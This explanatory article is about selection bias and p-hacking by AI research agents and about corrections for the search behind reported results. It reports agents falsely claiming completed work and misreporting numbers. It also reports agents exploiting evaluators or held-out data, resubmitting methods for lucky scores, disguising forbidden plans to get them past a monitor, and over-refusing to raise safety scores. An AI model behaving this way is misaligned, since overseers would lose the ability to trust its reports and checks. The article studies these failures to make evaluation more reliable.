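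The audit's findings are fairly reliable. On 60 other runs annotated by human experts, 87% of its findings matched a problem the experts had marked, and it caught 83% of the problems they marked. False alarms at that rate could not account for an average of 13 findings per run. However, these figures do not show that each finding would change a paper's conclusion.

### Selective reporting or invented work?

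*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark led from Carnegie Mellon University, asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. For each paper, a scientist who had worked on it proposed the direction and set the conditions for a good follow-up. None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table gives the reasons, and a submission can fail for more than one. The right-hand column is for Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the two open-ended projects.

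| Problem | All agents (135 papers) | Claude Opus 4.8 (15 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 | 15 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 12 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 9 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 4 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 3 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 1 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 |
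| At least one of these | 114 | 15 |

The benchmark has no category for selective reporting. The nearest is misleading comparisons or conclusions, with 21 papers, though some of those may have misled in other ways. In 23 papers, the agent used held-out data in development, which inflates a result much as p-hacking does. Far more papers, 68, claimed work that the agent had not done, but only two contained hard-coded results.

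An agent can falsely claim to have finished its work because it checked carelessly. One agent, running on Claude Fable 5, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that all the experiments had finished, but based it on the incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing, and the agent relied on it in later reviews.

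*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined the numbers in these papers more closely, labelling 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand and tracing each to the agent's files where possible. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported a score of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

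In the flattery example, an agent would make this kind of error if it recommended the wording from its fourth attempt but quoted the 35% flattery rate from its ninth. Whether that is p-hacking depends on why it happened. Careless errors should make the agent's method look better about as often as worse, while selective reporting would mostly make it look better. The labels record only whether a number has the right source, so they don't show whether carelessness or selection caused the error.

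Alfaqeeh and colleagues also summarise a clearer case of selection from another evaluation, InnovationEval (Owen, 2026). Its agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew about this selection. Once Owen removed the selection that fell outside the task's rules, little of the claimed improvement remained. The agents needed no instruction about which result to prefer, because a higher score was plainly better.

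### What could explain the difference?

The choice of model cannot explain the sharpest disagreement. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both of the papers in which log reviewers found no significant reward hacking, and it also wrote 15 papers for Into the Unknown, all of which failed the integrity check. The difference is in the criteria. The reviewers of the open-ended projects checked whether an agent had hidden or distorted work to make its conclusion more compelling, while the benchmark failed a paper for any of its listed faults. For example, the alarm agent generalized from a few failed signals to a claim of impossibility. This would probably count as contribution inflation under RIDAR's definitions, although it made the paper less marketable.

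The benchmark's pass mark is also demanding. Each paper had to meet every integrity criterion that applied to it, about 18 on average. A paper with an independent 95% chance of meeting each one would pass only 40% of the time. Even when Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, six of the nine agents, including the one on Opus 4.8, still had no passing papers.

The results also depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5 in a different setup, it passed twice as many as the official judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both judges ranked the groups of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and the open-weight developers in the same order, so comparisons between groups may be more reliable than any single failure rate.

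On the Into the Unknown benchmark, GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. RIDAR included none of the three models that passed on any papers, so the near-universal violations it found may partly reflect weaker models. Older systems had more obvious faults. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that agents built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code failed on three of four research ideas and tended to declare success despite obvious failures.

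There is only weak evidence that longer runs produce messier records and more false claims. Lee and colleagues measured the link between run length and integrity on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative value means that longer runs had lower integrity scores. The value was −0.31 when they compared different agents on the same paper, but −0.02, with a margin of error of about 0.2, when they compared one agent's runs across papers. The slowest agents were also among the weakest, which would explain the first result. The open-ended projects lasted for days, and the reviewers still found little to object to.

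Agents seem to commit a different kind of violation when they have a score to improve. In 88% of the runs on RIDAR's competition tasks, the agent either let the evaluation data shape its method or exploited the way the evaluator computed the score. The agents could open the files with the held-out answers but had been told not to use them to develop their methods.

The effect of demanding a positive paper is harder to assess, because none of these studies varied that demand while holding everything else fixed. The two open-ended projects required a paper and did not let agents abstain, but they accepted negative papers, which is what the agents wrote. The alphaXiv community gave null results full credit and got many of them. Into the Unknown set scientific targets, which 83 of the 135 submissions missed, and required a long list of files and experiments. Such a list gives an agent a reason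 to claim that it finished everything, which may be why false claims of completed work were so common there. Even so, one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed the target and did worse on all three test materials, and it wrote its paper around those results.

Much of the misreporting looks more like carelessness than a determined search for a favourable answer. Siow and colleagues reran 60 of their runs with a monitor that flagged violations while the agent worked, and the average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. In the eight runs that ended with more violations than before, the monitor had missed most of the remaining ones. The agents seldom ignored or rejected its feedback.

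Carelessness can still favour one answer if an agent checks some results more carefully than others. In the alarm project, a replication briefly seemed to contradict the agent's negative finding, so the agent rechecked the statistics and found an error. It was right to recheck, but an agent that rechecks only surprising results will correct the errors that go against its conclusion and leave those that support it, even if it runs no extra specifications.

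## What happened when agents were set to improve alignment scores?

RIDAR's competition tasks suggested that agents trying to raise a score tend to go wrong in different ways from agents writing a paper. In 2026, Anthropic published two studies in which the score measured alignment, meaning how closely a model behaves as its developers intend. In both, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers (AARs) raised the scores substantially. Part of the increase came from picking the best of many noisy attempts, and the studies give enough detail to show where.

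### A strong student with a weak teacher

If AI systems become more capable than their supervisors, people will have to train models whose answers they can't reliably judge. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, recreates a small version of this problem with two language models. A weak teacher with half a billion parameters labels the training examples, often wrongly, and a strong student with four billion parameters learns from those labels. In the main task, the models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

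The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct labels − weak model)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student taught with correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student that learns from the teacher scores 0.23 if it reaches 64.6% and 0.97 if it reaches 79.4%. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. Nine AARs running on Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The AARs each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, and they shared findings and code. Anthropic reports that agents without those suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score.

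The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. The scoring data were separate from the training data, and some came from different sources. But the agents used the scores to decide what to try next, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made their test set a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore the best score from a long search, measured on the same data that guided the search, while the 0.23 is the best from a much shorter search. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions suppressed cheating only when the cap was around ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser caps the agents used their submissions more carefully.

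### Does the method work elsewhere?

So large a rise is unlikely to be luck, and tests on other data support that. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on tasks in which the model judges whether a solution to a maths or coding problem is correct. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker there. The researchers allowed themselves to retune each method's settings for the new data, so selection may have slightly inflated these figures too.

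Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the null result is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect that they did a poor job of drawing out the model's own preferences between answers, and they list better ways that they had not tried. They may be right, but researchers tend to look for such explanations after an unwelcome null result and seldom after a welcome one.

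Some agents raised the score without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct and told the student to pick it. On code, one ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others inferred correct labels from small changes in the score. In one pattern, which took p-hacking a step further, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Using scoring data from different sources did not expose the maths and code shortcuts, because the same patterns held in that data. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

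### Ten alignment failures

In the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave the agents more benchmarks and stricter rules. They picked ten unwanted behaviours that public benchmarks already measure, and set a team of five agents to reduce each one in a small open model.

1. Four "librarian" agents survey the published methods.
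2. Each AAR, running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the survey and a shared leaderboard and chooses a method.
3. It writes a short paper that describes the method and the reasons for it, without results.
4. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the code matches the paper.
5. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
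6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result goes on the leaderboard for all five agents to see.

The team repeats this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop rising.

A method's score on each benchmark is how much of the gap it closes between the untrained model and a perfect result. If the untrained model behaves well on 60% of questions and the trained one on 80%, the method has closed half the gap. The agents work on three to five benchmarks at once, and the evaluator combines the scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the overall score when results are uneven. The winning method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would have been 36%. If a method makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall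 score is zero.

The table shows how many methods each team tried and the winner's score, both from an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Methods tried | Gap closed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 163 | 82% |
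| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it reads | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
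| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

Differences between the problems affected these scores more than luck over many attempts did. If luck had produced the scores, the teams that tried most would tend to lead, but sycophancy had the most attempts and the smallest gain, and reward hacking had the fewest attempts and the largest gain.

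The short papers work like preregistration. The system freezes each one before the agent sees a result and attaches it unchanged when the score arrives, so the agent can't rewrite its reasons to suit the outcome. That rules out one form of HARKing. But a reader can't tell from one frozen paper how many others there are, and a team that writes 150 honest papers and then presents the one with the highest score has still selected among 150 results.

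### Which data can still test the winner?

Each failure had a hidden benchmark. The agents knew it existed, but operating-system permissions kept them from seeing it. The hidden benchmark had to measure the same kind of failure in a different setting. For prompt injection, for example, it tested the model as an agent using tools. For power seeking and privacy, the researchers instead held back part of a benchmark that the agents were already working on. This is a weaker test because a method fitted to that benchmark's style could pass it.

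The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmarks for all ten failures. This is a fair test because nobody had used those benchmarks to choose that method.

Chen and colleagues then took the top few methods on each leaderboard and chose the one that did best on the hidden benchmark for further study. As they say, this made the hidden benchmark a validation set, so the chosen method's score on it was no longer an unbiased estimate. If the top three methods are equally good and each is scored on 200 hidden questions, chance moves each score by about 3.5 points either way, and the best of the three will look up to about 3 points better than it is. The bias is small because they chose among so few methods. A larger model trained with the chosen method also did well on the hidden benchmark, but that doesn't fully remove the bias, since a method that happens to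 suit those questions may suit them at either size.

Petri was the clean test because nobody had used its scores to choose a method. It is an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length, on both small and larger models.

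Petri loses that role once agents optimise for its score. In another experiment, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to raise the Petri audit score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Because the 65% is the highest result on the same audit that guided the agent's attempts, the real difference from the released model is probably somewhat larger than seven points.

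### The best of 150

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The participants submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, after working for up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The paper gives two reasons why the comparison favours the agents. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards. The researchers trained each human idea with three seeds, so its score is also steadier than an agent's single best run. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the deception gap in one run and 85% on average over several. Averaging over runs doesn't remove the upward bias, because each run's figure is still the best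 of many scores. The similar results do show that the search reliably finds good methods.

For two failures, Chen and colleagues tested how much the final gains on the leaderboard added by running 100 Petri audits on each of four methods with different rankings.

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
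| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the benefit came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard, and on deception the winner did no better than the median method. Chen and colleagues suggest that benchmark scores may stop being informative past a certain point, that small models may have little room left to improve, or that returns are steady but too slow to detect with four methods. Another possible explanation is the winner's curse, because luck on the benchmarks doesn't carry over to the audit. With only two failures and four methods each, the data fit any of these explanations. A positive score also doesn't guarantee improvement, since the method at the bottom of the leaderboard scored slightly above zero on deception but left the model worse than no training at all.

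### Working on a single benchmark

Scoring the agents on several benchmarks at once turned out to be essential. Chen and colleagues asked one team of agents to reduce prompt injection and scored it on a single benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse.

The researchers repeated this with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents and scoring each team on a different benchmark. The agents trained and scored 453 methods, and the median agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On benchmarks that a team had not worked on, the average change in score from its winning method was within 0.03 of zero.

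Luck can't explain the prompt-injection winner's gain on its own benchmark, because the gain remained when the researchers retrained the method from its source code before testing it. New questions from the same benchmark would probably confirm the gain too. The method had learned something real about the benchmark's format but little about the failure the benchmark was meant to measure, and only a different benchmark could reveal that. In the flattery example, a method might teach the model to resist the phrase "I'm pretty sure that…", which appears in every question in one collection, but leave it as flattering as ever to users who phrase things differently.

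A model can also score well on a single benchmark by refusing everything. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that the researchers rejected for refusing harmless requests had closed 80% and 95% of the gap, compared with 29% and 43% for the methods they accepted. One rejected model scored as safe because it refused almost everything, answering only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught this because they had added a check for it beforehand.

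### Cheating in 1,601 transcripts

After the runs, a monitoring system based on Claude models read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. "It's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", one wrote. In ten, the agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three of its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that was already good. Chen and colleagues didn't report any of the 39 as a winner.

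The 2.4% counts only broken rules, so it does not measure how much selection inflated the scores. Under the rules, reporting the best of several seeds or evaluation runs is cheating, but a team may keep the best of 150 methods. The difference between these practices can be small. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed the same published recipe. Resubmitting an unchanged method counts as cheating, but changing a minor setting first makes it ordinary research, even if the change has no effect and the new score differs only by noise.

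The monitor may also have missed some attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### When the welcome result is "nothing found"

P-hacking usually produces evidence of an effect that doesn't exist, but safety researchers often hope to find no effect. Developers want to find that a model does not deceive users, or that safety training has not damaged its abilities, and a test too weak to detect a problem will reliably find none.

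Suppose a model misbehaves independently in each trial with a probability of 1%. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in 100 trials is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If an agent runs three sets of 100 trials, the chance that at least one set shows no misbehavior is 1 − (1 − 0.37)³, or 75%. The agent can then report only that set, perhaps with a sensible reason for dropping the others, such as an unrealistic scenario or an ambiguous question.

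| Trials per set | One set finds nothing | At least one of three sets finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 75% |
| 300 | 5% | 14% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 2% |

An agent searching for an effect that doesn't exist finds one 5% of the time on each independent try, whatever the sample size. An agent searching for a clean result gets one 37% of the time with 100 trials, and a smaller test improves its chances. Nobody needs to intend this, since small tests are also quicker and cheaper. A reader who saw all three sets of 100 trials would find them all clean only 5% of the time.

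The August study includes a check of this kind, in which a null result is welcome. Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, with 200 or 300 questions per test, to see whether safety training had damaged it. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With so few questions, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points passes.

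Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Every drop passed the check. If training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the ten methods shared five untrained models and the same questions, but a real decline is by far the most likely explanation. The check was also more lenient than an ordinary significance test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. With 200 questions per model, any drop of 9.8 points or more would be significant in an ordinary test. To catch a drop of 5 points with this check, the researchers would have needed about six times as many questions.

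Chen and colleagues report all of this, and say that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged. In the abstract of the earlier version of their paper, they wrote that the methods worked "while preserving general capability", which they changed to "largely preserving" in the latest version. Anthropic's summary still says that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. Short accounts easily turn a null result from a weak test into a finding of no harm. The alphaXiv agents made the same mistake in most of their abstracts with null results.

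A search can also favor methods that barely pass such a check. In two week-long runs on larger models, the agents raised a combined safety score, and the researchers rejected any model that refused harmless requests significantly more often than the untrained one. Refusing more requests is an easy way to raise a safety score, so the highest-scoring models failed the check. On the smaller of the two models, the top score was 48.0, but the best that passed was 21.6, and that model's confidence interval only just reached the limit. On the larger model, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measurement noise affects the result. When agents submit hundreds of models and the researchers keep the highest scorer that passes, they will tend to keep one that refuses a little too much and passed by luck.

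The study's main safety scores are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored at least ten points below perfect. When failures are that common, a moderately sized test can show whether they have become rarer. But the rule also excludes rare failures. The benchmarks average about 200 questions, and a failure that occurs 1% of the time has about a 13% chance of never appearing in 200 trials. Chen and colleagues list rare and newly emerging failures as a gap in their approach, because the agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark.

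### Tasks that are hard to supervise

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute think the gap is much wider. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. They argue that the agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even without sabotaging the work. This could happen because some of the research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. These have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement of them is systematically flawed.

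One such task is deciding what a measurement means. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm just to see whether it does, so they test substitutes, such as honesty benchmarks or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the powerful model. Another is combining evidence. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of failing to detect that a model is covertly pursuing its own goals. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption about how models behave, which has a 5% chance of being false, and they all fail when it is, the chance is at least 5%. The overall assessment can therefore be far too confident even if no single study contains a mistake.

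People make these errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give reasons why agents' errors could be harder to find. Agents share weights and training data, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. They may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. And training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. This resembles p-hacking, with a reviewer's approval in place of the significance threshold. In most sciences, later work would eventually expose the errors, but the developers of a powerful AI system might discover a mistake only after releasing it.

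Anthropic's researchers cite this argument as a reason to automate the kind of work they chose. Chen and colleagues say that benchmark-scored tasks are comparatively safe to hand over, because benchmarks fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a method works. The earlier version called the benchmark "objective". Their results give this some support. When a team overfitted a single benchmark, a few more evaluations were enough to reveal it. No equally simple check exists for a judgement about whether a body of evidence makes a model safe to release.

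But a benchmark score shows only whether a method raised that score. Someone still has to choose benchmarks that represent the failure, and Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict how well a method developed on any one benchmark would generalise. This choice is a fuzzy task in Bowkis and colleagues' sense, and people made it in both studies. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually design the measures as well as optimise for them, and any hidden flaw in a measure would then affect all the research that relies on it.

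## What must a report disclose for a reader to discount the search?

Chen and colleagues published how many methods each team of agents tried, so a reader can see that the best method, which closed 82% of the deception gap, was one of 163 and allow for that. To discount a result in this way, a reader needs five facts about the search.

| What the report should state | In the flattery example | Why the reader needs it |
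|---|---|---|
| How many attempts the agent made | Nine | Each further attempt gives luck another chance |
| What varied between attempts | The prompt, the training seed, the questions | Attempts that reuse the same answers give luck fewer chances than attempts on new ones |
| What feedback the agent saw | The exact flattery rate each time | Exact scores let the agent fit its next attempt to the evaluation data |
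| When the agent would stop | At the first significant gap | Otherwise nobody knows how long it would have gone on if the ninth attempt had failed |
| How it chose the attempt to report | The one that was significant | An attempt chosen before the results came in needs no correction |

A search log lets the reader check these statements. For every attempt, including crashed and discarded ones, it should record the specification, the code, the seed, the result and the reason for keeping or dropping the attempt. Ding and colleagues propose a similar standard for a single run, which requires the seed, prompts, tool calls, model and outputs needed to reconstruct it. They do not accept a screenshot or a selected transcript. A method paper frozen before its result, as in Chen and colleagues' study, covers only one attempt.

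### How much do research agents disclose?

Ding and colleagues read the papers and public materials of 24 working research systems and recorded what each had released.

| Disclosure | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Prompts | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Number of attempts and rule for choosing the result | 16 of 24 | 67% |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 of 24 | 38% |

The two-thirds share in the third row is respectable, but it is the least certain of the four. When a second person labelled ten of the systems, the two labellers agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials but only 60% of those for selection rules. The second person worked from abstracts alone, so the disagreement mostly reflects how hard the rules are to identify.

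The 38% figure probably overstates the share of systems that come with a full search log. A seed lets a reader repeat the winning run, and a trace shows how that run went, but neither reveals the losing runs. If a system discloses its selection rule without its traces, readers cannot verify the number of attempts.

Some newer papers report the number of attempts alongside the best score. *PrimeScientist* (2026), which describes an agent that decides how to divide its research effort, does this for each task, but on one benchmark it counts only the attempts that produced a valid score. Attempts that crashed can safely be left out because they could not have won by luck, but attempts that the agent abandoned because their early scores looked poor should count.

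### How to correct a score when the count is known

The formula for repeated tests corrects a p-value for the search, raising the flattery agent's 0.025 to about 0.20 after nine independent attempts. Benchmark scores usually come without p-values, but a method from finance suits them.

Traders test a strategy by simulating how it would have performed on past prices, which they call a backtest. They usually judge it by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A computer can backtest millions of strategies, and the best of them will look good even if none has any merit. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed comparing the winner with the best result that luck would be expected to produce, instead of with zero. López de Prado and Lewis (2018), in *Detection of False Investment Strategies Using Unsupervised Learning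 Methods*, give this hurdle as

SR₀ = √*V* × [(1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))]

where *N* is the number of independent trials, *V* is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. The expression in brackets approximates the expected best of *N* draws, in standard deviations. For 100 draws it gives 2.53, close to the exact 2.51.

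The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + ¼(γ₄ − 1)SR²) )

for a strategy with Sharpe ratio SR over *T* returns. The terms γ₃ and γ₄ measure how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the returns are, and they widen or narrow the margin of error accordingly. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a strategy passes if it exceeds 0.95.

The hurdle can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested trading strategies over 139 days, after 545 logged trials of various kinds. The hurdle was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4 annualized, and none of the strategies came near it.

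The same reasoning applies to any agent that reports its best result, as Gençay (2026) argues in *What survives honest evaluation?*. Suppose an agent tries to improve a model that answers 70% of a benchmark's questions correctly. It makes 100 attempts, and the best scores 73%. The scores have a standard deviation of one point, but retraining the same configuration also moves the score by about a point, so luck could account for all of the variation. The table shows how the 73% looks for different numbers of independent attempts.

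| Independent attempts | Best score expected from luck | Deflated probability for 73% | Chance that luck gives 73% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| 7 | 71.4% | 0.947 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 72.5% | 0.680 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 73.3% | 0.399 | 74% |

With 100 attempts, the agent's three-point lead is only half a point larger than the lead expected from luck alone. A reader who thought the 73% came from a single attempt would conclude that the lead was almost certainly real.

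The third column is a stricter test than its 0.95 threshold suggests. After 100 attempts, a score must lead by about 4.2 points to pass, and luck alone would produce such a lead in only about one search in 670. A reader who wants an ordinary 5% error rate can use the last column, which requires a lead of about 3.3 points. A score that fails the deflated test may therefore still reflect a real improvement.

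Neither version detects cheating. Gençay planted a strategy that could see future prices, and its Sharpe ratio of 35 passed the test easily. An agent that had trained on the benchmark's answers would also pass, because its high score would not be due to luck.

### Attempts that resemble each other

The correction assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent's attempts rarely are. In an earlier table, 100 tests with a pairwise correlation of 0.8 had a 36% chance of a false positive, about the same as nine independent tests. In the benchmark example, the 73% looks solid if there were 7 effective attempts and doubtful if there were 100.

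López de Prado and Lewis estimate the effective number by grouping similar strategies. They convert the correlation between each pair's returns into a distance, so that similar strategies are close together. An algorithm then finds the number of groups that best separates the strategies, and they use this number as *N*. A reader could group attempts at a benchmark the same way, by comparing which questions each attempt answered correctly.

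To discount the search, a reader needs the individual results as well as the scores. *VST* (2026), a paper on a system in which agents search for trading signals, reports the top 20 of 852 candidate portfolios and calculates a hurdle from all 852. It could not calculate the complete correction because its log held each portfolio's Sharpe ratio but not the underlying returns. It describes the hurdle as an upper limit because the portfolios were correlated.

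An agent can also lower its own hurdle. In a second study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay let an agent accept a trading strategy only if it beat the score expected from luck across all the trials so far. This hurdle depends on both the number of scores and their spread. Adding near-copies of an average strategy lowers it, because the smaller spread outweighs the larger count. For example, after 30 attempts with a spread of one point, the hurdle is about 2.1 points above the average. If the agent adds 70 attempts that all score exactly the average, the spread falls to 0.54 points and the hurdle to 1.4. An agent that mostly tries minor variations would lower the hurdle unintentionally. Gençay proposes setting a minimum spread in advance or never letting the hurdle fall.

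Of the 37 searches that included the hurdle, 36 ended without a strategy that passed it, while all 16 searches without the hurdle reported a strategy. Neither kind of search found strategies that were clearly better than nothing on later data, so the hurdle changed only what the agents reported. A hundred trials in these searches were equivalent to only six to eight independent trials.

### Attempts that escape the count

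The harder question is often which attempts belong to the search. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026) describes several campaigns in which agents built systems for searching telecom support tickets. It reports the best system, which one agent found after 17 experiments. A reader who corrected for 17 attempts would miss every experiment in the other campaigns. The same problem arises when agents work in parallel or restart after a disappointing result, and keeping a separate log for each run doesn't solve it. The report has to count every attempt that could have supplied the reported result.

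*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) calculates such a count for a trading agent. Eight settings with two or three values each give 2,916 configurations, and five seeds bring the total to 14,580. The results table has eight rows. The paper does not count further variants of the experiment as separate searches because they did not search the same grid. Counting them would raise the total to 145,800.

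By the formula above, the hurdle is about 1.5 standard deviations for eight trials, 4.0 for 14,580 and 4.5 for 145,800. Mistakenly counting rows therefore changes the hurdle much more than the choice between the two larger numbers does. A rough but honest count is far better than none, and a reader can check whether the conclusion holds with a count ten times larger.

An agent that keeps its own log may leave things out. Balaji and colleagues recover an agent's choices from its code instead of its description, and classify every line of the script as part of a choice or not. This helps show what varied among the surviving scripts, but it cannot recover deleted ones. A log kept by software can also hide failures. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), a study of agents that revise their own instructions, found that a simulation that failed for technical reasons still appeared in the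 results, with an empty transcript and no score, while the benchmark software reported no error.

A report needs to include the raw result of each attempt, because a log of the agent's own verdicts can show a steady series of successes that the scores don't support. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compared agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged scores. On a model-training task, the agents claimed improvements several times more often than they occurred, because rerunning a configuration changed the score by more than most of their edits did. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real.

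The log is safer if the evaluator writes it. In Gençay's system, the agent can test a strategy only through a single program, which records every evaluation. This record is complete as long as the agent cannot score strategies elsewhere. An agent with a copy of the evaluation data, as in RIDAR's competition tasks, could try a hundred variants privately and submit one.

### Running the agent on data with no effect

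A null-data check works without counting the agent's attempts. The researcher removes the effect from the data, for example by shuffling a column, and runs the agent on the result with the same prompt, tools and budget. Any support the agent then reports is false. Repeating this many times gives the false-positive rate of the entire procedure, including the search, however many attempts the agent made and however similar they were. Gunsilius and colleagues' simulation was a check of this kind, and their agent reported false support in 97 of 99 data sets.

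For the flattery method, the researcher could give the agent two copies of the model trained in the same way and tell it that one had received the new method. If 20 of 99 such searches produced a gap at least as wide as the reported one, the corrected p-value would be (20 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.21. That is close to the 0.20 from the formula, and the researcher could calculate it without knowing that the agent made nine attempts.

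In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 published data sets. Each came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether better-looking instructors get better teaching ratings, which the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each data set 100 times as it was and 100 times with every column shuffled independently.

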